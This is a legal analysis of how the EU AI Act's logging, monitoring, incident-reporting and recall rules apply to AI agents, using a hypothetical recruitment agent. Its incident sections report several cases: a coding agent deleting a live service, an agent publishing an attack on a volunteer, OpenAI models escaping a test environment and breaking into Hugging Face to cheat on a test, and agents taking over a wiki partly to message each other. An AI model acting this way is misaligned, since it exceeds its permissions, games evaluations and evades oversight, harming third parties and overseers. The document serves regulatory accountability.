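Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment agent decides what to log.

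With a good log, an investigator could see that the agent opened a CV, read a note about earlier invitations, gave the applicant 41 points and queued a rejection. The log could also show how long the manager took to approve it, but it wouldn't show why the model gave that score. Many models write out their reasoning, but that text doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

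Standards may eventually make logs more uniform. Nannini and colleagues list the draft standards prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

Even a thorough log covers only what passes through the agent's own software. If the vendor hosts the agent, several parties hold the information an investigator would want:

| Information | Usual holder |
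|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls, notes and approvals | Vendor, with the retailer seeing part of it |
| Changes to the model | Model supplier |
| Changes to an outside service, such as a skills test | The company that runs the service |
| Whom the retailer interviewed and hired | Retailer |
| What a rejected applicant could really do | The applicant |

The vendor (under Article 19) and the retailer (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article requires the model supplier or the company behind the skills test to keep anything.

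Six months of logs is enough to investigate a single bad decision soon after it happens, but may not cover the start of a gradual change in behaviour. If the agent's notes start to influence its rankings in January and an applicant complains in September, the January logs may be gone. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an inspector could still read how the agent performed in tests before sale, but there may be no record of when its behaviour changed.

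### What the provider must monitor

Article 72 requires the vendor to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), an online copy of the law. The data are meant to show whether the system still meets the essential requirements. Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, so it should notice if a change in the skills test shifts the agent's rankings.

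The data may come from deployers or from other sources. The vendor of a hosted agent can calculate much of what it needs, such as shortlisting rates and the number of emails per task, from its own logs. It can also track how often managers overturn a rejection, but that rate may fall either because the agent has improved or because managers have stopped checking its decisions.

For other data the vendor needs the retailer. The logs don't show whether the applicants the agent rejected would have been good at the job, and hardly any retailer could tell the vendor, because nobody sees how those applicants would have performed. A bad hire eventually becomes obvious, so a monitoring system that relies on feedback from managers will collect much more information about people the agent wrongly favoured than about people it wrongly rejected.

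Article 72 doesn't require the vendor to send its findings to the authority regularly. A vendor that discovers a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authority under other provisions, but if it finds a slow decline that it considers harmless, it doesn't have to tell the authority unless an inspector asks.

The European Commission has not yet explained in detail what good monitoring involves. A list on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments, includes planned guidelines on post-market monitoring and on reporting serious incidents. The monitoring guidelines may arrive only three months before the recruitment rules start to apply.

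### How to measure drift

The vendor needs a fixed baseline to notice drift. The dated copies of tools and memory that Nannini and colleagues recommend can serve as one if the vendor also saves the standing instructions and the model version. The vendor also needs a fixed set of tests, for example 500 invented applications for ten invented jobs, run with a dummy email tool so that no real person gets a rejection.

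The vendor can then give January's agent and June's agent the same applications and count harmful actions, such as rejecting an applicant who meets every stated requirement or sending a rejection before a manager has approved it. If June's agent does worse, the vendor can restore January's notes and repeat the tests to see whether the change in the notes is the cause.

Counting harmful actions requires a definition of harm, and harm is easier to define for some tasks than for others. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act's concept of accuracy presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so often no single answer is correct. The same applies to ranking two decent candidates. The vendor can test for clear errors, but it will miss a gradual change in which acceptable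 answers the agent chooses.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes measures that don't need a correct answer, such as how consistent an agent's responses are and how its use of tools changes over time. Rath combines twelve such measures in an Agent Stability Index and tests the idea with simulations rather than agents in commercial use. These measures could give the vendor an early warning, for instance if the office agent suddenly stops opening applicants' cover letters. But a changed pattern isn't necessarily a worse one and, like Ferrario's composite score, the index can hide a decline in a single measure.

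### How many runs it takes

A model can respond differently to the same request, so a few runs prove little. Suppose the office agent took a harmful action in 1% of tasks when the vendor assessed it, and the vendor wants to know if the rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the power). The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs *n* for each version:

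*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate, 0.01, and *p*₂ the new one, 0.02. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 follow from the chosen significance level and power. The result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of the old version and 2,300 of the new one. The number grows quickly as harmful actions become rarer:

| Rise in harmful actions | Runs needed per version |
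|---|---|
| From 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| From 0.01% to 0.02% | About 235,000 |

To be comparable, the runs must be independent and drawn from the same mix of tasks. Real use rarely meets these conditions. For example, a retailer that recruits warehouse staff in spring and accountants in autumn would see different results even if the agent had not changed.

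A retailer with 200 applications a month would need almost a year to collect 2,300 runs of one version, and the model supplier might replace the model before then. Small deployers can therefore notice only drastic changes. A vendor with 500 such customers would collect 2,300 runs in less than a day.

However, pooled data can hide drift that affects only some customers. If the rate doubles at one customer in 20, the average rises only from 1% to 1.05%, and the vendor would need about 640,000 runs per version to detect it. Memory causes this kind of local drift. The vendor would do better to copy each customer's agent, with its notes, and run the fixed tests on the copy. This requires computing power and permission to use the customer's data, but it doesn't depend on how many people apply for jobs.

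Judging the results of 4,600 runs by hand, at three minutes each, would take 230 hours, so most vendors will want software to do it. A vendor that repeats the comparison every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Comparing groups of applicants takes even more data. If the agent shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women, the vendor needs about 6,000 applicants of each sex to detect the gap with the same confidence. Testing the agent on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex takes fewer runs.

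### When the provider must report an incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
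- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. If the provider doesn't have all the facts in time, it can file an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority.

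The reporting period starts when the vendor becomes aware of an incident, so a vendor that monitors its agent badly may never have to report anything. Such poor monitoring would breach Article 72, but an authority that receives no reports has little reason to suspect it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed interpretation of these terms. The Commission had to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025 but only published the draft in September, and it took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

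### The Kiro case

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted the software and settings that a live service depended on. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that this caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

Even if the high-risk rules had applied at the time, Kiro's provider would probably not have had to report this under Article 73. The duty to report covers only high-risk systems, however much damage other systems cause, and writing and deploying code is not one of the uses in Annex III. A coding agent could be high-risk if its provider intended it as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, but an ordinary programming tool has no such purpose.

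Even if the agent had been high-risk, a 13-hour outage would not have met the standard for disruption of critical infrastructure, however many businesses it affected. A cloud service may well be critical infrastructure, and the draft guidance gives disruption of social and economic activities as an example of a serious disruption. But the disruption must also be irreversible. To judge this, the European Commission suggests asking, for example, whether physical infrastructure must be rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost. If the agent had also destroyed the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the provider would have had two days to report it.

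Harm to property is a more promising category, but the draft fits software poorly. Under the draft, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The amount of the loss isn't decisive, but it "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price", and a production environment that a company built itself has no purchase price. The draft also considers whether the owner can restore the property, so an incident that would otherwise be serious may not have to be reported if the owner has a good backup.

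This is a strange result for market surveillance. A backup limits the harm to one customer, but the agent still tends to delete things, and the next customer may not have a backup. The Commission describes Article 73 as an early warning system, and such a system ought to cover that tendency.

### Wrongful rejections and other unreported harms

Unfair rejections by the office agent can count as serious incidents because they may infringe EU law on equal treatment. The draft gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. It also counts indirect harm, so the vendor isn't exempt from reporting just because a manager made the final decision.

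However, the draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale", a condition that Article 3(49) does not set for fundamental rights. The Commission argues that the reporting duty concerns serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive many reports that require no action. This argument has some merit, since an authority with hundreds of trivial reports could easily miss an important one.

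But the scale of the harm is hard for any one retailer to see. If the agent wrongly rejects 30 women at each of 400 retailers, 12,000 women lose a chance at a job, but each retailer sees only 30 doubtful decisions. The vendor can recognise the pattern only if it combines its customers' data. The filter would be less harmful if the final guidance stated that providers must count affected people across all their customers.

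Under the draft, the results for different events would probably be as follows:

| Event | Reportable under Article 73? |
|---|---|
| The office agent rejects women more often at hundreds of retailers because of their sex | Yes |
| It rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity | No, the scale is too small |
| It misreads CVs at random and rejects 1,000 qualified people | Probably not, unless this infringes a fundamental-rights obligation |
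| It favours applicants from certain schools | Only if this leads to unlawful discrimination on a large scale |
| It queues 300 discriminatory rejections, and a manager stops them | No, because nobody suffered harm |
| A coding agent deletes a production system, and engineers restore it | No |

The vendor may still have to warn the authority about the 300 queued rejections, since they show a risk to fundamental rights. But that duty has no fixed 15-day deadline, and the vendor has more room to decide that it has already solved the problem.

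The list of harms also omits damage to a person's reputation. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent using the software OpenClaw that, in February 2026, wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project. Under the draft, such an attack is a serious incident only if the agent is high-risk and the attack either seriously harms the victim's health or breaches a fundamental-rights obligation on a large scale.

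### Why the cause is hard to establish

Under the draft guidance, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test is sensible for a single faulty part, but an agent's decisions usually depend on several at once.

Suppose an AI agent is screening a job applicant whose CV has two columns. The company that makes the agent's file converter has released an update that drops the right-hand column, which contains her work experience. The agent's new model penalises missing experience more heavily than the old one did. The agent's notes favour applicants from another school. A manager approves her rejection after four seconds. If any one of these things had been different, she might have got an interview.

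The vendor doesn't need to separate these causes before reporting. The converter, the model and the notes are all part of the agent it sells, and a reasonable likelihood that the agent as a whole caused the harm is enough. The manager's haste doesn't change this, because the draft also covers indirect causes.

Deciding whether to report is harder when another company's system is involved. If the agent uses scores from another company's skills test and that company has changed its scoring, the vendor may honestly conclude that its agent worked as intended. The test company may reply that its scores are accurate and that the agent gave them too much weight. Each could decide that it has nothing to report. The threshold of reasonable likelihood should lead both to report, but each company sees only part of the evidence.

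The draft also limits causation to cases where the customer used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way, and excludes harm due to users' unexpected use or errors. Almost everything an agent does starts with a user's instruction, so a provider can often blame the wording. Kiro's provider, for instance, could argue that the customer should never have given the agent permission to delete a production environment. The exclusion makes sense for bizarre uses, but the Commission should make clear that it does not cover short or careless instructions.

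To find out which part of the agent caused a change in behaviour, the vendor has to replay the decision with different combinations of old and new versions, which is possible only if the old versions still exist. Four suspected changes give 16 combinations, and testing one change at a time would miss a fault that appears when the new model reads the old notes.

The provider's own repairs can destroy the evidence too. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73(6) prohibits it from altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. For the office agent, the easiest remedy for drift is to delete its notes, which are also the best evidence of what went wrong. An agent also keeps changing its memory as it works, so the vendor should save a complete copy before doing anything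 else.

### Complaints

Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain under Article 85. The complaint does not require a listed harm or a large number of victims, so it can cover many of the cases that Article 73 leaves out.

The people affected by an agent can tell authorities little because they know very little themselves. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection email. A retailer that uses a high-risk AI system in hiring must tell applicants so, and under Article 86 of the AI Act some people can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. But applicants can't see how the agent treated everyone else, and they usually can't tell bias from ordinary competition for a job.

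Complaints are more informative when an authority can combine them. Ten complaints about ten retailers might all concern the same agent, but the applicants probably don't know its name. The authority could discover the connection by asking each retailer which product it used. Trade unions and equality organisations could also collect cases, and the EU's whistleblower rules protect employees of the vendor who report infringements.

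The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance. Article 85 of the AI Act doesn't give a job applicant who complains a right to a particular outcome or to the job.

### Hugging Face and RubyGems

The reporting duties for high-risk systems have not yet been tested in a real case, but a similar duty for model providers has. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone has built a high-risk system on the model. The supplier of the model inside a coding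 agent may therefore have to report an incident that the agent's own provider does not.

The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets limits of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025.

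In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did so to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office. Reporting worked as the legislators intended, even though the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

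An earlier incident came to light through outside researchers, who revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The registry's operator had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

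OpenAI may not have had to file an incident report. The company confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but described their tasks as harmless and could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be, and suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly. Four days without new registrations may not amount to serious harm to property. But if the researchers are right that the agents attacked the registry, the incident fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches well, and OpenAI probably had to report it within five days of learning about the attack.

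Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for about two months and wrote some 18,000 posts, partly to exchange messages with one another. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that an incident report had arrived, and The Next Web likewise takes him to mean a report on the wiki. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, but the published statements don't make clear which.

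How a company labels an incident internally may affect whether the company reports it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki takeover as misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developers didn't intend. The code sets a deadline for reporting security breaches but none for reporting strange behaviour that causes no clear damage. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover as well.

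Sources also disagree on whether the duty covers models still in testing. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident mainly to a research model it had never released, and The Next Web reads Article 55 as applying only once a model is on the market. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

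The Hugging Face case may not resolve whether the reporting duty begins only with release, since one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the duty begins only with release, a company whose unreleased model breaks into someone else's systems could lawfully not report it. The AI Office could still question the company, as it has since questioned OpenAI, but only after learning of the incident from someone else.

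## Investigating, correcting and recalling an agent

Once an authority suspects a problem with an agent, it has to find out what the agent does, decide whether this breaks the AI Act and, if so, make a company change the agent or switch it off. The main procedure is in Article 79, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Until the high-risk rules start, authorities can use it for little more than prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. So suppose again that the vendor first sells the office agent in January 2028 and has assessed it for ranking job applicants.

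### Suspicion and evaluation

The procedure begins when an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance, defines a product presenting a risk as one that could harm certain public interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended or foreseeable use. Article 79 uses this definition but limits it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that keeps deleting companies' data may therefore cause large losses without presenting a risk in this sense.

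The authority doesn't need proof of a breach to start an investigation. It must then evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act, so a complaint about discrimination can lead to questions about logging or human oversight. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also involve the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. These bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough to decide the matter.

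The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, but after a provider reports a serious incident, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### Documents, data and source code

Article 74(12) gives authorities full access, as far as their tasks require, to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it. This works well for a company that trained its own CV-ranking model. The office agent's vendor rents its model, so it can hand over its own test applications and results but probably not the training data. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

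The authority can obtain an agent's standing instructions and stored notes, which may explain a change in its behaviour better than the training data does. Article 74(12) doesn't mention them, but Regulation 2019/1020 lets the authority demand any relevant data on a product's compliance and technical aspects, wherever a company stores it. The notes may contain personal data about applicants, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to data they strictly need.

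The rules on source code are stricter. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. For an agent, the code is mainly the software around the model. Reading it can show whether that software holds each rejection until a manager approves it, or whether the approval step exists only in the standing instructions. But the code won't show why the model prefers one applicant to another, so the restriction probably matters less for agents than for older kinds of software.

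The authority doesn't always have to prove that the agent discriminates. Article 21 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. If the provider can't show that it considered how the notes affect rankings, it has probably breached its duty to manage risks under Article 9. That breach is much easier to establish than the reason the agent rejected a particular applicant.

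### Inspections and test purchases

Authorities can inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Member states may require court approval for some of these powers. Under Article 74(5) of the AI Act, authorities may also inspect and sample AI systems remotely.

An inspector could therefore pose as a small retailer, open an account for the office agent and give it invented applications to rank. The cover identity matters more than it would for a toaster, because the vendor controls every account and could give a known inspector a more careful version of the agent. Reverse engineering is less useful, since a hosted agent's software stays on the vendor's servers.

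The European Commission also lists remote monitoring among the authorities' powers. Article 74(5) is narrower, because it allows remote inspections and sampling but doesn't give the authority a permanent connection to the agent.

### Why testing one copy proves less

A design fault that makes one toaster overheat will affect the others of the same model, but a fault in the office agent may affect only some customers. An inspector who opens a new account gets an agent with default settings and no stored notes, much as it was on the day of sale, while the complaint may concern one that has worked for the same retailer for eight months. If stored notes have distorted the rankings at one customer in 20, an authority that examines ten customers' agents, chosen at random, has a 60% chance of missing the problem (0.95<sup>10</sup>). It would have to examine 59 to have a 95% chance of including at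 least one affected agent.

A single failure by the agent is also harder to interpret than a toaster catching fire, because the agent's answers vary from one run to the next. Every agent makes some mistakes, so the authority usually has to show that this one makes more of them, or worse ones, than the requirements allow.

By the time the authority runs its tests, the vendor may have replaced or repaired the version that led to the complaint. In July 2026 the legislators gave the AI Office an express power to order companies to keep data and documents. Regulation 2019/1020 doesn't expressly give national authorities this power, so they should use their right to take copies as early as possible.

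The best sample is therefore a set of exact copies of customers' agents, like those the vendor should use in its own monitoring. The vendor of a hosted agent can produce them fairly easily. If the agent runs on customers' own machines, the authority may have to ask each customer for a copy.

### The order and what follows

If the authority finds that the system doesn't comply with the Act, it must require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator may be the vendor, or the retailer if the retailer is breaking the rules. The European Commission's *Article 79* reproduces the steps, and Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 adds the right to comment.

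| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | No fixed limit |
| Operator comments on the planned order | At least 10 working days, or after the order if the case is urgent |
| Operator corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days |
| If it fails to, authority restricts the system nationally and notifies the Commission and other member states | Without undue delay |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | Three months from the notice |
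| Commission decides, if there is an objection | Six months from the notice |

For prohibited practices, the last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days.

An operator that receives an order must correct all the affected systems it has supplied across the EU. If the operator fails to act adequately, the authority can prohibit or restrict supply on its national market, or withdraw or recall the system there. The authority's notice to the other member states must identify the system, describe the breach and include the operator's arguments.

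If nobody objects within three months, the national measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the European Commission consults the authority and the operator and decides under Article 81. It either requires all member states to act against the system or makes the first state lift its measure. Other authorities don't have to wait for this decision, because under Regulation 2019/1020 they must presume a product non-compliant once one authority has found it so, unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

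Fifteen working days may be too short for a proper repair. If the fault lies in a model the vendor rents, the vendor can't retrain it and will probably have to switch models or disable a function. The repair may also count as a substantial modification, in which case the vendor must reassess the parts it affects.

The Commission has six months to decide, which is a long time for an agent. The supplier may have replaced the model twice by then, so the vendor could argue that the disputed agent no longer exists. An order should therefore describe the fault, such as using notes on past invitations to rank applicants, instead of citing a version number.

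### Corrections without an order

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for an authority to act. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk, it must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority.

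Vendors will probably make most corrections voluntarily. American regulators, for example, rarely have to order medical-device recalls, because manufacturers usually start them voluntarily (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). But a vendor that considers a fault harmless can fix it overnight, and the authority then never learns how often the agent goes wrong.

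### Dangerous but compliant systems

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights and then require the operator to remove the risk. The European Commission reviews the measure afterwards.

Article 82 could let the authority act on an agent's combined effect across many users, even if no specific requirement covers that effect. Suppose 400 retailers use the office agent and it ranks job applicants with long career breaks slightly lower. The effect at each retailer might be within the limits the vendor tested, but an applicant might get the same low ranking from every large employer in town.

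### Wrongly classified systems

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly treat a system as not high-risk. The authority can check the classification, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and impose a fine if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

However, Article 80 mentions only systems that a provider classified as non-high-risk under Article 6(3), the exemption for minor tasks. A vendor that promises help with any office task may claim that its agent was never intended for a use in Annex III, in which case Article 80, read literally, doesn't apply. This shouldn't matter much, because the authority can still evaluate the agent under Article 79 if it presents a risk, and conclude that it is high-risk. It can also use Article 83, which covers formal failures such as a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity or registration. A vendor that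 wrongly believes its agent isn't high-risk will probably lack all three.

### Harm without a breach

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages people's calendars. The agent isn't high-risk, does nothing prohibited and makes clear that it is an AI. But when users ask it to tidy their calendars, it sometimes deletes their reminders to take heart medication.

An authority can evaluate this agent under Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk to health. But it can order a correction under that article only if the agent breaches the Act, and this one doesn't. The authority can't use Article 82 either, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces also limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules.

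Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 provides another possible basis. It requires authorities to act if a product, when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, "is liable to compromise the health or safety of users" or doesn't conform to the law. These conditions are alternatives, so authorities can act on a risk to health or safety without finding a breach. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends Regulation 2019/1020 to all AI systems within the Act's scope, including the calendar agent. On this reading, the authority may order the company to stop the agent deleting medical reminders.

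The company could reply that Regulation 2019/1020 gives way to more specific provisions with the same objective. It could argue that the legislators limited their specific rule for compliant but dangerous AI systems to high-risk ones, so they presumably meant to exempt the others. This argument is serious, but the general law gives way only "in so far as" a specific provision regulates the matter, and Article 82 doesn't regulate systems outside the high-risk category. Article 82 also covers fundamental rights, so it still has a purpose if Article 16 remains available. The authority therefore has the better case, though a court could decide otherwise.

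Even on this reading, Article 16 protects only the health and safety of users. It does not cover a rejected job applicant, who is not a user of the office agent and whose lost chance at a job is not an injury. It also does not cover a coding agent when the only harm is the destruction of a company's data.

Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020 may go further. It requires authorities to act against products that present a serious risk, and its definition of risk extends beyond users and beyond health and safety to other public interests that the applicable product law protects. The AI Act names fundamental rights among its aims, so an authority could arguably prohibit any AI system within the Act's scope that seriously threatens those rights. But Article 19 covers only risks that require rapid intervention. A court might also doubt that the legislators meant to give authorities such broad power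 over systems they had otherwise left largely unregulated.

Free and open-source agents are even harder to reach. Under Article 2(12), the AI Act doesn't apply to them unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules. If the calendar agent were open-source and exempt, the authority could not rely on Article 16 or 19 through the AI Act.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for software

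Under the AI Act, a recall can mean disabling a system where it is, while withdrawal only prevents further supply. In practice, both depend on where the agent runs:

| Agent | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the vendor | Stop opening new accounts | Switch off existing accounts |
| Installed on customers' machines | Stop offering downloads and licences | Disable copies remotely, or get customers to remove them |
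| Built on freely copied model weights | Take down the files | Contact known users, with no way to reach the others |

A vendor can recall a hosted agent within minutes, much faster than a manufacturer can collect 50,000 kettles. But the recall also cuts off customers who use the agent only to book meeting rooms. Authorities must act proportionately, so a fault in a general office agent's rankings will rarely justify switching it off entirely. If they do switch it off, the vendor should preserve its notes and logs, which investigators may still need.

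Stopping an installed agent depends largely on whether the vendor built in a way to disable it. If the agent sends each request to a model on a remote server, cutting off its access may be enough. If everything runs on the retailer's own machines, the vendor can only ask the retailer to remove it. The authority can also issue an order to a retailer that continues to use a non-compliant agent, but it must first know which retailers have copies. It can require the vendor to disclose its distribution network and how many copies it has supplied.

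Freely copied weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest to recall because the developer may not know who has them and can't disable them remotely. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else is effective, an authority can require a website to remove content referring to the product and, if the website refuses, require service providers to restrict access. This may slow new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. The definition of a recall in Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act covers any measure "aiming" to disable a system, so a developer might meet this definition while thousands of copies remain in use.

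An authority can still act against a company that used the weights to build its own recruitment agent, because that company is the agent's provider. But the authority has to find such companies one by one.

### Partial remedies

For most faults, an authority will want the agent changed but left on the market. Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 allows the authority to require the operator to bring the product into compliance. Where the risk arises only in certain conditions, as with a fault that affects only recruitment, the authority can require warnings or set conditions for further supply.

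| Remedy | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the email tool | Tell the agent to send an email | It uses a webmail site through the browser |
| Restore an earlier version | Compare the model, instructions and notes with dated copies | The supplier has switched off the old model |
| Require approval of rejections | Try to send one without approval, and check approval times | Managers approve everything |
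| Stop the agent using old notes | Compare rankings with and without the notes | It finds the same pattern in personnel files |

Removing a tool is usually the quickest remedy, but the authority has to consider what the agent can do with its remaining tools. If an agent loses its email tool but can still use a browser, for instance, the vendor may also have to block webmail sites.

Restoring an earlier version is possible if the vendor kept the dated copies that Nannini and colleagues recommend. The old version may lack later security fixes, so restoring it is often best as a temporary measure.

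Although human approval is easy to add, it is hard to tell whether it works. To test it, the vendor could mix a few invented, obviously well-qualified applicants into the agent's proposed rejections. If the managers approve those rejections too, the remedy isn't working.

### Verifying a fix

Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to have procedures for checking that companies have made the corrections. An authority might check a repaired kettle by testing the new part. To check an agent, it should repeat the tests that revealed the fault and add some the vendor has never seen, because the vendor could otherwise tune the agent to pass the known tests.

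A small test can make a weak repair look successful. If the agent sent unapproved rejections in 1% of tasks and the repair only halved that rate, a test of 100 independent runs would still show no failures about 61% of the time.

Waymo's self-driving taxis show how difficult this can be even when a company can update its whole fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled vehicles over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Waymo said it had finished updating all of them in November, before the formal recall.

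In November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

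These figures don't prove that the update failed, because the rate of violations may have fallen even if most of them came after it. The vehicles may have driven many more miles after the update than before. Comparing the two periods would require the number of encounters with school buses in each. But the case shows that a company can install a fix on every vehicle and the regulator may still not know a year later whether it was adequate.

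The office agent would be harder to check than Waymo's vehicles. Waymo operates the vehicles itself, and a school bus camera can record a clear violation. Hundreds of retailers use the agent with different settings, and no camera records that it passed over a qualified applicant.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The largest body of evidence on AI recalls comes from medical devices in the United States. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They counted each combination of a device and a recall number as one event, so a device could appear several times.

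One study found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those examined. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. At the end of the study, 108 events, or 59%, were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

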